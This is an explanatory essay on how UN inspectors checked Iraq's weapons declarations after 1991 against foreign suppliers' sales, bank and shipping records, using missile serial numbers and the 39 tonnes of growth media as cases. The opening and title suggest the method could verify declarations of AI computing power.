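# How Supplier and Import Records Exposed Iraq's Undeclared Weapons Programmes, and Whether the Method Works for AI Chips and Cloud Contracts

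## Iraq's duty to declare its weapons programmes

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to declare its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check the declarations. For four years Iraq gave them false or partial accounts. The inspectors exposed many of the falsehoods by comparing Iraq's statements with the records of foreign companies, banks and governments that had handled its purchases. If governments come to require AI developers to declare how much computing power they hold, inspectors could check those declarations in the same way, because the firms that sell AI chips and rent out data centres will have their own records of those sales and rentals.

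### The three resolutions of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an international coalition drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the terms of the formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1. Iraq had to give up, under international supervision, all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any nuclear weapons or material usable in them. The ban also covered components, laboratories and factories. The Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare the "locations, amounts and types" of all the banned items.

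Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April and sent its first declaration on 18 April, according to the *Chronology of Main Events* published by UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission that the resolution created to carry out inspections. The first inspections turned up items that Iraq had left out. In August the Council unanimously adopted a second resolution, *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of every programme, open access to records, and an end to hiding, moving or destroying equipment. The full text, printed in *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991), also covers nuclear work that Iraq described as civilian and records the Council's finding that Iraq's April notifications were incomplete.

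A full, final and complete disclosure, or FFCD, was Iraq's formal declaration on one weapons programme, meant to cover its whole scope, holdings, components and production sites. Iraq submitted the first biological and missile FFCDs in May 1992 and the first chemical one in June. In the biological document, it admitted only a "defensive" programme, according to the United Nations chronology. It submitted new biological and chemical versions in March 1995. In September 1997 Iraq submitted its fifth biological FFCD, by UNSCOM's count, and an international panel of experts unanimously found that one incomplete and technically flawed too.

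In *Resolution 715 (1991)*, adopted on 11 October, the Security Council approved plans for continuing to monitor Iraq after disarmament. The plans required Iraq to update every six months its declarations on equipment with possible weapons uses. The Council also asked the inspectors and its sanctions committee to devise a way to monitor other countries' future sales to Iraq, which led to an export/import mechanism that began work in 1996. Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful, according to UNSCOM, and did not accept them until late 1993.

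### The inspectors and their powers

UNSCOM inspected the biological, chemical and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) formed a special group, the IAEA Action Team, to inspect the nuclear programme. The agency had already carried out inspections in Iraq before the war under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. UNSCOM had almost no precedents to follow. The treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, governments were still negotiating the one against chemical weapons, and there was no international system for checking missiles. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) records that UNSCOM, chaired by Rolf Ekeus of Sweden, had no more than a dozen officers and experts at its headquarters in its first months.

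UNSCOM did have access, at least on paper. In an exchange of letters in May 1991, Iraq agreed that inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice, interview people, take samples, and receive, examine and copy records. The right to copy records was important later because it allowed inspectors to compare the buyer's copy of a contract with the seller's. UNSCOM could also direct the IAEA to nuclear sites that Iraq had not declared. The IAEA began inspecting in May 1991 and UNSCOM in June.

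UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over its archives and inspected Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) and the longer *Compendium* (2007) record what both commissions had learned. Neither covers the nuclear programme, which remained the IAEA's responsibility.

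### Why sanctions gave Iraq a reason to declare and a reason to hide

The Security Council had cut off most trade with Iraq within days of the invasion of Kuwait. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, though the ban on selling arms to Iraq would stay. An honest declaration was therefore the fastest way for Iraq to regain its oil revenue. UNMOVIC judged that if Iraq had supplied complete and coherent information at the start, the inspectors could have finished the process without delay.

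But the inspectors would destroy or remove the prohibited items that Iraq declared, and an Iraq under embargo could not easily buy replacements. UNMOVIC listed the wish to keep such items as one of seven likely motives for concealment. The others were to continue some missile work and revive other programmes later, to keep foreigners out of security sites, to protect senior officials, to hide evidence of past chemical attacks, to shield foreign suppliers, and to prevent other states from spying under cover of the inspections. UNMOVIC could not say which motive mattered most. The wish to shield suppliers would have given Iraq a reason to omit the transactions that outside records could confirm.

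Together, these motives favoured a declaration that looked complete but was not, which is roughly what Iraq attempted. UNSCOM (1999) wrote that Iraq had acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities. Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational force of prohibited missiles. In March 1992 it admitted withholding weapons and said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. Secret destruction was itself a breach of Resolution 687, and no inspectors had been present to witness it.

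Iraq also offered disclosure in exchange for concessions. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes a meeting in Baghdad at the end of May 1995, at which Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Ekeus that Iraq wanted statements that the chemical, missile and nuclear files were closed and that monitoring was running. If Iraq received them and liked its prospects, it would address the biological question in late June. Oil revenue was probably not the government's first priority, though, since UNMOVIC recorded that from 1991 until 1996 Iraq declined the Council's offers to let it sell limited amounts of oil under United Nations control.

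### Why the inspectors needed someone else's papers

A government that falsifies a declaration can also falsify or remove the supporting documents. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had removed almost all relevant documents from its declared sites by the time inspections began in 1991. When an Iraqi declaration matched an Iraqi file, it might have been only because the same office produced both. In its early years, UNSCOM reported favourable conclusions to the Security Council that generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It had to revise them after August 1995, when Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, left the country and a hidden cache of documents was discovered.

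In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles of the Scud type, a Soviet design that it had imported and modified. In 1995 UNSCOM's experts, helped by Iraqi admissions, put the true figure at 83. Iraq had overstated the number by six to conceal that it had been making Scud-type engines itself. Inspectors need independent evidence to detect a false figure like this, because nothing about the number 89 looks wrong by itself.

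A foreign seller's records can provide a check on Iraq's declarations. The seller writes them to get paid, satisfy customs and keep its accounts, often years before any inspector takes an interest. Banks, shippers and licensing authorities also keep papers on the sale, sometimes in a third country through which the goods passed. Iraq would have had to alter every copy to erase a purchase, and most were in places where it had no authority. UNMOVIC wrote that acquisitions left "multiple fingerprints" outside Iraq as well as inside it. Supplier records also helped because Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked to the inspectors but did not know exactly what they had handed over, and in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

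Supplier records are harder to falsify, but they can still be incomplete or misleading. Companies that had helped a weapons programme had reasons to keep quiet, and their governments varied in how much they would share. Iraq also bought several hundred tons of one key chemical with a false end-user certificate, a buyer's signed statement of who will use an exported good and for what. In such a case, the seller's copy of the certificate may be authentic even though the statement in it is untrue. Supplier records can also reveal only what a country buys abroad. The method suited Iraq because it bought so much from foreign suppliers, including chemical-processing equipment, missile parts and the nutrient powder on which it grew bacteria.

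Many of these purchases were dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Hospitals use bacterial growth media for diagnosis, and ordinary chemical plants need corrosion-resistant vessels, so buying them was not in itself evidence of a weapon. A sales record can prove that Iraq bought such goods and how much it bought, but not what Iraq did with them. The inspectors therefore had to ask where the whole quantity had gone.

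### The material balance

UNSCOM called the material balance the cornerstone of its verification work. It is a sum that sets what Iraq acquired, by import or by its own production, against what remained and what it had used up or destroyed:

**unexplained quantity = acquired − (still present + shown to be used + shown to be destroyed)**

The clearest worked example covers the 819 Scud-type combat missiles that Iraq declared it had imported. UNSCOM listed what happened to them and gave the evidence for each entry.

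| What happened to the missiles | Number declared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Iran-Iraq War, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for a number of firings |
| Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all firings |
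| Destruction under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM verified the destruction |
| Secret destruction, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; engine remains from 83 missiles |

The declared numbers add up to 819, so by Iraq's own account no missiles are missing. (The 85 in the last row comes from a later declaration than the 1992 figure of 89.) The formula counts only what Iraq could show. Uses account for 686 missiles, supervised destruction for 48, and the excavated engine remains for 83. None of the declared missiles was left, so the number unaccounted for is 819 − (0 + 686 + 131) = 2. UNSCOM's commissioners also said in November 1997 that they were satisfied about 817 of the 819.

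This sum is reliable only if the figure for what was acquired is complete. A state that supplies every figure can leave an item out of both "acquired" and the other terms, and the sum will still balance. For the missiles, a foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components, which UNSCOM called essential. UNSCOM had no evidence of a second supplier, but that did not prove there was none. Import records also could not show how many missiles Iraq had built itself. An Iraqi inventory listed seven Iraqi-made missiles among those destroyed in secret, and UNSCOM never verified what happened to them.

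The other terms are also uncertain. The count of 686 "used" missiles rests mostly on Iraqi documents, and outside sources confirm only some of the firings. UNSCOM warned that it had relied on Iraq's declared totals in many of its balances without verifying them. In 1999 it declined to present a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm basis for either side of the balance.

The word "shown" also puts the burden of proof on Iraq. In August 1998 Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either demonstrate that it still held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because the Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose, and Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. That seems the right rule for inspectors, since a state could otherwise defeat them by destroying its records. But under this rule, goods that Iraq really destroyed without witnesses or records remain unexplained,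 along with anything it may have hidden. The searches after the 2003 invasion had to distinguish between the two.

### Timeline

The main events, with the dates in July and August 1995 as UNSCOM reported them that October:

- **April 1991 to March 1995:** Iraq submits false or incomplete declarations.
- **1 July 1995:** Iraq admits an offensive biological weapons programme.
- **7 August 1995:** Hussein Kamel leaves Baghdad for Jordan.
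- **17 August 1995:** Iraq gives a far larger account of its biological programme.
- **20 August 1995:** UNSCOM takes possession of the document cache.
- **December 1998:** The inspectors withdraw from Iraq.

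## The records Iraq's purchases left, and how inspectors obtained them

Iraq imported most of what its weapons programmes needed. More than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items for the chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of companies moved the goods through intermediate ports and countries. The suppliers ranged from government agencies to individual brokers, and only some knew what Iraq wanted the goods for.

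These figures exclude the nuclear programme, and they may be too low. UNMOVIC explained in a footnote to *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a later version of the same account, that it had based the chapter on information in Iraq's own 2002 declaration. The count could therefore miss suppliers that Iraq never named.

### One purchase, step by step

If an Iraqi chemical weapons plant needed a corrosion-resistant vessel in the early 1980s, the purchase would have gone through much the same stages as any other industrial import. No international controls applied to such equipment then, and the chemical programme had permission to order directly from abroad.

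The plant's engineers met to decide what they needed. The plant sent out a tender (an invitation to bid, with the specifications attached), and manufacturers replied with offers. After negotiations, the plant signed a contract with one of them. To pay, it opened an account for the purchase at the Central Bank of Iraq or at Rafidain Bank, which had a corresponding account at a bank abroad. The Iraqi bank then issued a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller once the seller presented the shipping documents. The seller, who was normally responsible for shipping the goods to Iraq, loaded them onto a vessel and took the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) to the bank to collect payment. When the vessel arrived, the plant signed a certificate of delivery.

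UNMOVIC called all the records that such a purchase produced "procurement data". The table arranges them by stage. The types of record come from UNMOVIC's list, and the last two columns are based on ordinary trade practice.

| Stage | Records | Who held copies | Could Iraq alter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Notes of meetings, technical requirements | The plant and the agency above it | Yes, every copy |
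| Tender | Specifications, letters, offers | The plant; each company that received the tender | Only the Iraqi copies |
| Contract | Signed contract and annexes | The plant; the seller | Only the Iraqi copy |
| Payment | Letter of credit, account records, transfers | Iraqi bank; foreign bank; the seller | Only at the Iraqi bank |
| Shipment | Bill of lading, insurance, export customs entry | The seller, carrier, insurer and customs office | Only copies sent to Iraq |
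| Transit | Trans-shipment and customs papers | Freight handlers and customs offices in third countries | No, unless an Iraqi company carried the goods |
| Delivery | Iraqi customs entry, delivery certificate | Iraqi customs; the plant; often the seller | Yes, except for any copy sent abroad |

The engineers' notes would have been the best evidence of what the vessel was for, but Iraq held the only copies. The foreign records were better evidence of what Iraq had bought, how much and when. Sometimes they also suggested the purpose, because a manufacturer knew what special adaptations the customer had asked for. Even a company that lost the bid might have had the specifications on file.

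Delivery dates could disprove Iraq's claims about how it had used imported parts. Iraq declared that it had used up 14 imported turbo-pumps, which feed propellant into a rocket engine, in tests of Scud-type engines. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) recounts that UNSCOM obtained documents proving that two of the pumps had arrived six months after Iraq claimed to have tested them.

### How export controls lengthened the chain

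In 1984 a United Nations mission found that combatants had used chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war, and some governments began to require licences to export chemicals that could be used to make them. The next year several countries formed the Australia Group, an informal arrangement to harmonise these rules, and its members later extended licensing to dual-use equipment. In 1987 seven states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to coordinate how they licensed exports of missiles and missile technology.

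Iraq later acknowledged that the controls had hurt its programmes. The chemical programme ran short of equipment and of precursors, the ingredients for chemical agents. The biological programme tried and failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated production plant. A project to develop a two-stage missile with another country also suffered.

But Iraq kept buying, moving many of its orders to countries that had no such rules or did not yet enforce them. It also bought more of some items than it needed, in case supplies became harder to get. UNMOVIC added in the later version of its account that Iraq also tried to buy foreign companies outright to acquire their technology.

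Most of the changes, however, put more organisations between the weapons programmes and the manufacturers. Inside Iraq these were front companies, which buy on behalf of a hidden user. The State Organization for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme under cover of the oil business. The Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID) bought for the research centre that housed the biological weapons programme. The health, agriculture and oil ministries ordered some laboratory equipment for the biological programme, and the Ministry of Industry ordered machine tools for missile projects. A seller that checked on such a customer would have found a real institution with an ordinary reason to want the goods.

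The front company bought through brokers with offices in third countries. The brokers obtained end-user certificates in those countries, so the paperwork showed a non-Iraqi buyer. A foreign trading company then bought the goods from the manufacturer on the broker's behalf. A series of freight handlers moved the goods to a country neighbouring Iraq, and an Iraqi shipping company brought them over the border. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had obtained over 1,000 tons of precursor chemicals in this way. The arrangement was expensive because it required extra bank accounts in several countries and every intermediary added to the cost.

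The longer chain produced more records, because each broker, bank and freight handler had its own. But the manufacturer's file now showed a trading company in another country as the customer, so investigators needed the papers of everyone in between to link the sale to Iraq. Iraq also paid some brokers in cash, which it sent to its government offices abroad for officials there, mostly connected with the Iraqi Intelligence Service, to hand over. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq did this to avoid procedures that left a paper trail.

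The biological programme avoided the controls more simply, by taking most of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate work. Even complete and accurate sales records for that equipment could have shown nothing suspicious.

Under sanctions, Iraq's purchases were still vulnerable to interception in transit. Between 1993 and 1995, a foreign individual under contract to several Iraqi missile establishments visited three countries in search of parts for guidance systems. In one of them he opened an office and several bank accounts, and shipped parts onward through a chain of private companies. Authorities in a transit country intercepted one of the shipments. George reported in *Flight International*, apparently about the same affair, that the equipment had reached Amman on a flight from Moscow. Iraq first denied trying to buy the parts, then acknowledged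 that some had arrived in Baghdad.

### Eight sources of evidence

UNMOVIC's 2005 account lists eight sources from which United Nations inspectors reconstructed these purchases. Three of them supplied information from outside Iraq.

The governments of supplier countries were the inspectors' main source of data on Iraq's purchases when verification began. The data helped inspectors judge whether Iraq's declarations were complete, but governments could supply only what they had recorded. In October 1995 David Davis, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that comprehensive information on relevant exports to Iraq was not available because many of the items had not needed a licence. He added that the government had given a select committee lists of the export licences issued for Iraq from 1987 to 1990 (Hansard, 1995). Licence files were probably least useful for the years before export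 controls, when Iraq was buying most openly.

Inspectors also approached suppliers, with or without the help of their governments. A supplier could describe first-hand what Iraq had asked for, in what quantity and with what modifications, and whether the two sides had carried out the contract. Specific data from suppliers helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of undeclared chemical process equipment that Iraq had bought for its weapons programme.

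The third outside source was information that individual states had collected themselves, presumably much of it through intelligence work. It included details of contacts among Iraqi agencies, middlemen and foreign suppliers. Such information was the most likely to connect a manufacturer's sale to an Iraqi user when several brokers stood between them.

The inspectors found the rest of their evidence in Iraq. Equipment carried brands, model numbers and serial numbers, and chemicals and growth media came in labelled packaging. Shipping marks on the crates often included a code for the end user, which could link the goods to an organisation that the contract did not name as the buyer. UNSCOM also used original packaging to trace the company that had sold Iraq bacterial growth media, and that company's sales figures became central to the biological weapons case.

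Inspectors searched ministries, agencies and companies and found papers from every stage of a purchase, from the drafting of specifications to shipment. They also went to Iraqi bank branches to examine the accounts of organisations they suspected. Codes on accounts, contracts and letters of credit identified the organisation whose budget had paid for the goods, even when another organisation had signed the order. But inspectors could make little use of the codes until they understood how Iraq organised and financed its weapons programmes.

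Inspectors interviewed everyone from senior procurement managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods. A driver might know nothing about the contract but remember where he had unloaded. The last source was Iraq's own declarations, which named suppliers and described purchases.

Iraq could interfere with much of the evidence on its own territory by removing files or preparing witnesses. The labels that foreign companies had put on the goods were harder to interfere with, because Iraq would have had to find and remove them all. The sources were also more useful together. A label could lead inspectors to a supplier, and the supplier's file could show purchases that Iraq had not declared. When inspectors asked about those purchases, Iraq sometimes named other suppliers, whom the inspectors could then approach.

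### Confidentiality and refusal

Governments and companies had good reasons to be careful about sharing files on sales to Iraq, which might expose a company to prosecution, embarrass the government that had licensed the exports or reveal how an intelligence service had learned of them. UNMOVIC found that states handed over their most sensitive procurement information only after they were satisfied that the inspectors kept such information secure.

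UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges that UNSCOM had difficulty giving that assurance because many of its staff were on loan from governments. A state deciding whether to share a company's records had to consider whether an inspector might pass them to his own government. Both commissions also lacked a good system for registering and retrieving documents, and some documents went missing or were stolen.

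UNMOVIC tried to solve the problem by recruiting its own staff and creating a single office to receive outside information. Governments could give intelligence only to that office or to the executive chairman, and they received nothing in return. This protected the commission's independence, but UNMOVIC conceded that the one-way flow may have discouraged some governments, which would have liked to know whether their information was useful.

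Inspectors and governments said little publicly about suppliers. In November 1991 the latest United Nations report still lacked the "long-awaited list" of countries and corporations that had supplied Iraq (Los Angeles Times 1991). In April 1995 a member of Parliament asked which Western companies had sold Iraq materials for biological weapons. Davis replied that the government did not comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies, and that any substantiated offence would be a matter for the courts (Hansard 1995). UNMOVIC later left the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals out of its published history. This silence probably helped the inspectors get more files, but it prevents outsiders from checking most individual cases.

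Even with these protections, some suppliers and governments did not cooperate. In 2005 UNMOVIC wrote that it could not clarify several important aspects of Iraq's procurement because former suppliers and their governments were unwilling to disclose how they had helped. It dropped that explanation from the later version and said only that the gaps existed. In January 1999, nearly eight years after the ceasefire, UNSCOM was still waiting for replies from several governments before it could verify Iraq's declarations on foreign purchases. Private companies often withheld information too, and UNMOVIC concluded that it would be "naïve" to expect full cooperation from them.

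Because of the refusals, inspectors could not treat the lack of a record as evidence that no sale had taken place. Companies that had knowingly helped a weapons programme had the most to hide, so the missing files may well have included some of the most important.

### The advantage of not showing what they held

Iraq did not know which records the inspectors held, so it often named suppliers they had not known about. UNMOVIC did not explain Iraq's reasoning, but a simple calculation shows why this uncertainty could have led Iraq to name them.

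Suppose an Iraqi official is deciding whether to list a supplier in a declaration, and let *p* be his estimate of the probability that the inspectors already have the supplier's records. If they do, leaving the supplier out exposes the declaration as false, at a cost *C*. If they do not, listing the supplier gives them a new lead, at a cost *L*. He does better to list the supplier when

***p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *L***

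If being caught omitting a supplier would hurt him three times as much as giving the inspectors a new lead, he should list any supplier he thinks they are more than 25% likely to know about. Some of those suppliers will be new to the inspectors.

If the inspectors had published their list, the official would have known which suppliers he could safely omit. Secrecy therefore helped the investigation as well as the suppliers. But inspectors lost some of this advantage whenever they challenged Iraq with a document, because Iraq then knew they had it and could adjust its story. They had to choose between using a record to win one admission and keeping it secret to test later declarations.

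Even with that uncertainty, Iraq's declarations were incomplete. In March 2003 UNMOVIC counted almost 500 missile-related imports for which Iraq had not adequately identified the supplier, along with about 70 in the chemical field and 40 in the biological. Iraq often described the source as the "local market", although the goods had clearly come from abroad. By then it was buying much of its foreign equipment through private Iraqi traders, so it could easily end its account of a purchase with the trader and not identify the foreign supplier.

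### The missile serial numbers

The inspectors' most complete outside record was the seller's list of serial numbers for the 819 imported Scud missiles. UNMOVIC did not name the seller, but the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, identified it as the Soviet Union.

A nearly complete list was possible because the missiles were large, countable objects with numbered parts, and because they came from a single state, so inspectors did not have to combine the files of dozens of companies. According to *Scud*, a reference page of the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM received numerous reports that Iraq had also imported Scuds from other countries, but found no evidence that it had. Few of Iraq's other purchases were as easy to trace. A chemical from one seller looks much like the same chemical from another, and nobody can identify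 it by number after it has gone into a reactor.

Serial numbers allow a stricter check than a count. Suppose Iraq had declared that it destroyed 85 missiles and shown inspectors the remains of 85 engines. The totals would agree even if ten of the engines came from missiles that Iraq had listed as fired in the war with Iran, so ten intact missiles could remain hidden. With serial numbers, inspectors can match each engine to a particular missile and check whether Iraq has reported something different about that missile elsewhere.

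The Iraq Survey Group recovered Iraq's own records of all 819 missiles, which listed their serial numbers and what had happened to them, beginning with 45 delivered in 1974. Iraq had reportedly never shown these records to the United Nations. The group's evidence suggested that Iraq had instead based its declaration on the secret destruction of missiles on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others who had seen, or claimed to have seen, what happened to them. Because this method was prone to error, some of the discrepancies that UNSCOM found may have come from faulty memories, and an inspector could not have distinguished these from lies by looking only at the numbers.

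The recovered papers accounted for 816 missiles and contained attempts to explain the other three. A diary recorded that engine number 878426 had flown in a test in December 1990, but its remains turned up among the missiles Iraq had secretly destroyed, and forensic tests showed it had never fired. The explanation given was that technicians had used another missile's engine in the test. The Iraq Survey Group judged the accounting for the other two missiles incomplete. For one of these, the Iraqis had found a nozzle in 1992 with a partly illegible number. They proposed two readings, but neither matched any missile Iraq had received, and when they searched the debris again in 1996 they could not find the nozzle.

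Inspectors could not confirm from the seller's list how Iraq had used the missiles. Iraq said it had used 14 of them as targets in a project to develop missile interception. Some Iraqi documents supported this, but UNMOVIC could not verify it independently and doubted that Iraq would have used up valuable operational weapons in that way. Those 14 were among the 817 that UNSCOM had accepted as accounted for. George Robertson, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that Iraq might still be hiding a small number of Scud-type missiles, because it might also have assembled some itself and because there were doubts about the secret destruction (Hansard, 1999).

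## Biological weapons: 39 tonnes of growth media

Growth medium, the powder used to grow bacteria, has no serial numbers, unlike the Scud missiles, so inspectors could only compare weights. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of the powder in a single year, supposedly for hospitals that used less than a fifth of a tonne a year, and that 17 tonnes had disappeared. Less than three months later Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

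### A programme of ten people

Iraq later said that its leadership had decided, soon after accepting the ceasefire terms in April 1991, to remove all traces of the biological programme and admit only to research. According to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, Iraqi staff scrubbed the buildings, burnt filters and removed the production records. By the time the first biological inspectors arrived that August, the Iraqis had finished the clean-up and rehearsed a cover story.

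Iraq kept to this account for four years. In its March 1995 disclosure, it still described a small research programme at one site, Salman Pak, where ten people had written ten basic papers on three kinds of bacteria before the work ended in autumn 1990. In *U.S. Policy in Iraq*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Spertzel (2002) called Iraq's position in these years a categorical denial.

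UNSCOM made its first real progress when it began setting up long-term monitoring. Iraq had to declare equipment and materials at its hospitals, universities, vaccine plants and food factories that could be used for weapons, and its declarations contradicted one another and the inspectors' findings. Before 1994, UNSCOM had sent only three purely biological missions to Iraq and three combined with chemical inspections. In 1994 it sent thirteen. That December it began auditing the ten sites where the information conflicted most, and set out to examine the records of organisations that imported biological equipment.

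One of these was TSMID, the biological programme's purchasing office. Officially it belonged to the Ministry of Trade, but its staff worked for the programme's parent body, the Technical Research Centre. UNMOVIC quotes a January 1986 Iraqi directive under which TSMID "will be the civilian cover" for the centre.

### The sum

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 10 April, which conveyed an UNSCOM report to the Security Council, compares the growth media Iraq imported with the amount inspectors had accounted for. Iraq acknowledged that TSMID had imported very large quantities in 1988, and UNSCOM put the total at nearly 39 tonnes. Inspectors had accounted for about 22 tonnes, which was still stored in Iraq.

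**39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes in storage = 17 tonnes unexplained**

Iraq said that TSMID had bought the powder for the Ministry of Health, whose hospital laboratories used it for diagnosis. But by Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used a total of less than 200 kg a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted more than 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the powder for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals would have used no more than about one tonne.

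The figure for hospital use came from Iraq, and UNSCOM complained that it kept changing. But even if hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq declared, the 1988 imports would have lasted almost 20 years. Iraq also had no reason to understate the figure, because heavy hospital use was its innocent explanation for the imports.

Quantities of dual-use goods are rarely so easy to judge. *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, Smithson's notes to her book on the inspections, quotes Marie Chevrier's argument that almost any biological agent has a range of quantities that would suit either a peaceful or a hostile purpose. Within that range, an outsider has to judge the owner's intentions. Growth media have a similar range. If TSMID had imported 400 kg, it might only have been stocking up for two years.

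Thirty-nine tonnes was far more than hospitals would import, but UNSCOM noted that factories also use such media in bulk, for example to make vaccines. The quantity therefore disproved Iraq's explanation that the media were for hospitals, but did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. Iraq might have done better to say that the media were for its vaccine plants, although inspectors could then have compared that claim with the plants' output. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had moved growth media from Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, to one of its veterinary vaccine companies to help conceal the evidence.

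### Why it could not have been a mistake

Iraq said the size of the 1988 import was a one-time mistake. If the total had been the only oddity, inspectors would have found this hard to disprove, because a clerk can easily add a zero or two to an order. But UNSCOM also compared TSMID's purchase with how hospitals normally buy growth media.

| | Normal hospital supplies | TSMID's imports in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
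| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year for the whole country | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1–1 kg packages | 25–100 kg drums |
| Types | The full range that hospitals need | A few types, none of them among those hospitals use most |
| Buyer | The Ministry of Health's own import division | TSMID |

Hospitals buy the powder in small packages because it deteriorates quickly once opened and a diagnostic test needs very little of it. A clerk who added two zeros to a hospital's order would have received a hundred times as many small packages, but TSMID received drums, the largest of which held at least six months' supply for every hospital in Iraq. Drums of that size suit a user who can empty one quickly, such as a factory.

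The types of media were also wrong for hospitals. TSMID had bought only a few of the types that hospitals need and had left out the most common ones, which a mistake in quantity should not have caused. According to United Nations inspectors, the types it did buy were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum, both of which Iraq admitted its military researchers had studied.

The Ministry of Health kept placing its usual small orders through its own import division. Months after TSMID bought 2¼ tonnes of two media, the ministry bought a few kilograms of the same two. If TSMID had been buying for the ministry, the ministry would already have had enough of both to cover all hospital use for more than 11 years. Its buyers evidently either did not know about this stock or knew it was not for them. Their orders are perhaps the best evidence that TSMID's purchase was not a mistake, because they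 were routine and the buyers probably did not expect anyone to compare them with TSMID's.

UNSCOM also had information that Iraq had bought more growth media in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found evidence in Iraq of additional supplies in large packages. Purchases in three successive years would make Iraq's explanation of a one-of-a-kind mistake harder to believe. UNSCOM did not publish the weight of the later purchases. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives a total of 42 tonnes imported before 1991, of which the monitoring team found 22 tonnes unused at several sites. The later purchases probably account for at least part of the extra three tonnes. These figures raise the unexplained amount from 17 tonnes to 20.

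TSMID may not have made all the later purchases. UNMOVIC found that another office under the Ministry of Trade resumed significant imports for the biological weapons programme in 1990. That office had bought for Salman Pak before TSMID took over. Inspectors who searched suppliers' files only for TSMID's name could have missed the 1990 imports.

### The "recreated" documents

Iraq also had to account for the missing 17 tonnes. It said that the authorities had distributed them to many hospitals in 1989, in the original packages, and that rioters had destroyed them all in the unrest after the Gulf War. To support this, Iraq gave inspectors documents showing that a Ministry of Health store had received the growth media and sent some of it to regional health centres.

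Iraq first presented these documents as proof and only later admitted that it had "recreated" them, saying the originals had all been destroyed, misplaced or lost. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account from 1996, calls them forgeries. An honest official might also have reconstructed lost files, but he would have told the inspectors so when he handed them over.

Iraq's story about the riots would explain why both the powder and the records of where it had gone were missing. But Iraq also said it had sent no growth media to hospitals in regions without riots, such as the Baghdad region. For this to be true, officials in 1989 would have had to send 17 tonnes, about 85 years' supply for the whole country, only to regions where riots would break out two years later.

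Iraq did not try to replace the media that the hospitals had supposedly lost, although it still had large amounts of the same media in good condition. UNSCOM inspectors found these flaws by working out what else would have happened if Iraq's story were true, then checking whether it had. They did not need foreign records to do this.

### Orders that suppliers confirmed and Iraq denied

TSMID had also bought four filling machines in 1989, which Iraq acknowledged when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence. Iraq said the machines were for a biological pesticide project at Salman Pak, but it had never declared such a project there. It then claimed that bombing had destroyed them, but it produced no scrap, and it had previously declared that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the air war and lost none. The purchase itself proved little, because factories use filling machines for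 many products, but Iraq's changing account of it was more suspicious.

In two other cases, potential suppliers told UNSCOM about orders that Iraq denied. One confirmed that TSMID had tried to order several virulent strains of anthrax known to be suitable for weapons. Another had information that Iraq had ordered a sophisticated air filtration system for a laboratory building at Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. When inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, Iraq said that page was lost.

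A material balance cannot detect an order the supplier never filled, because the goods never enter the "acquired" column. The supplier's correspondence can still show what the buyer wanted. It may be easier to obtain than a record of a completed sale, since a company that did not deliver has less to fear from an investigation. But the evidence for each of these two orders was one company's word against Iraq's.

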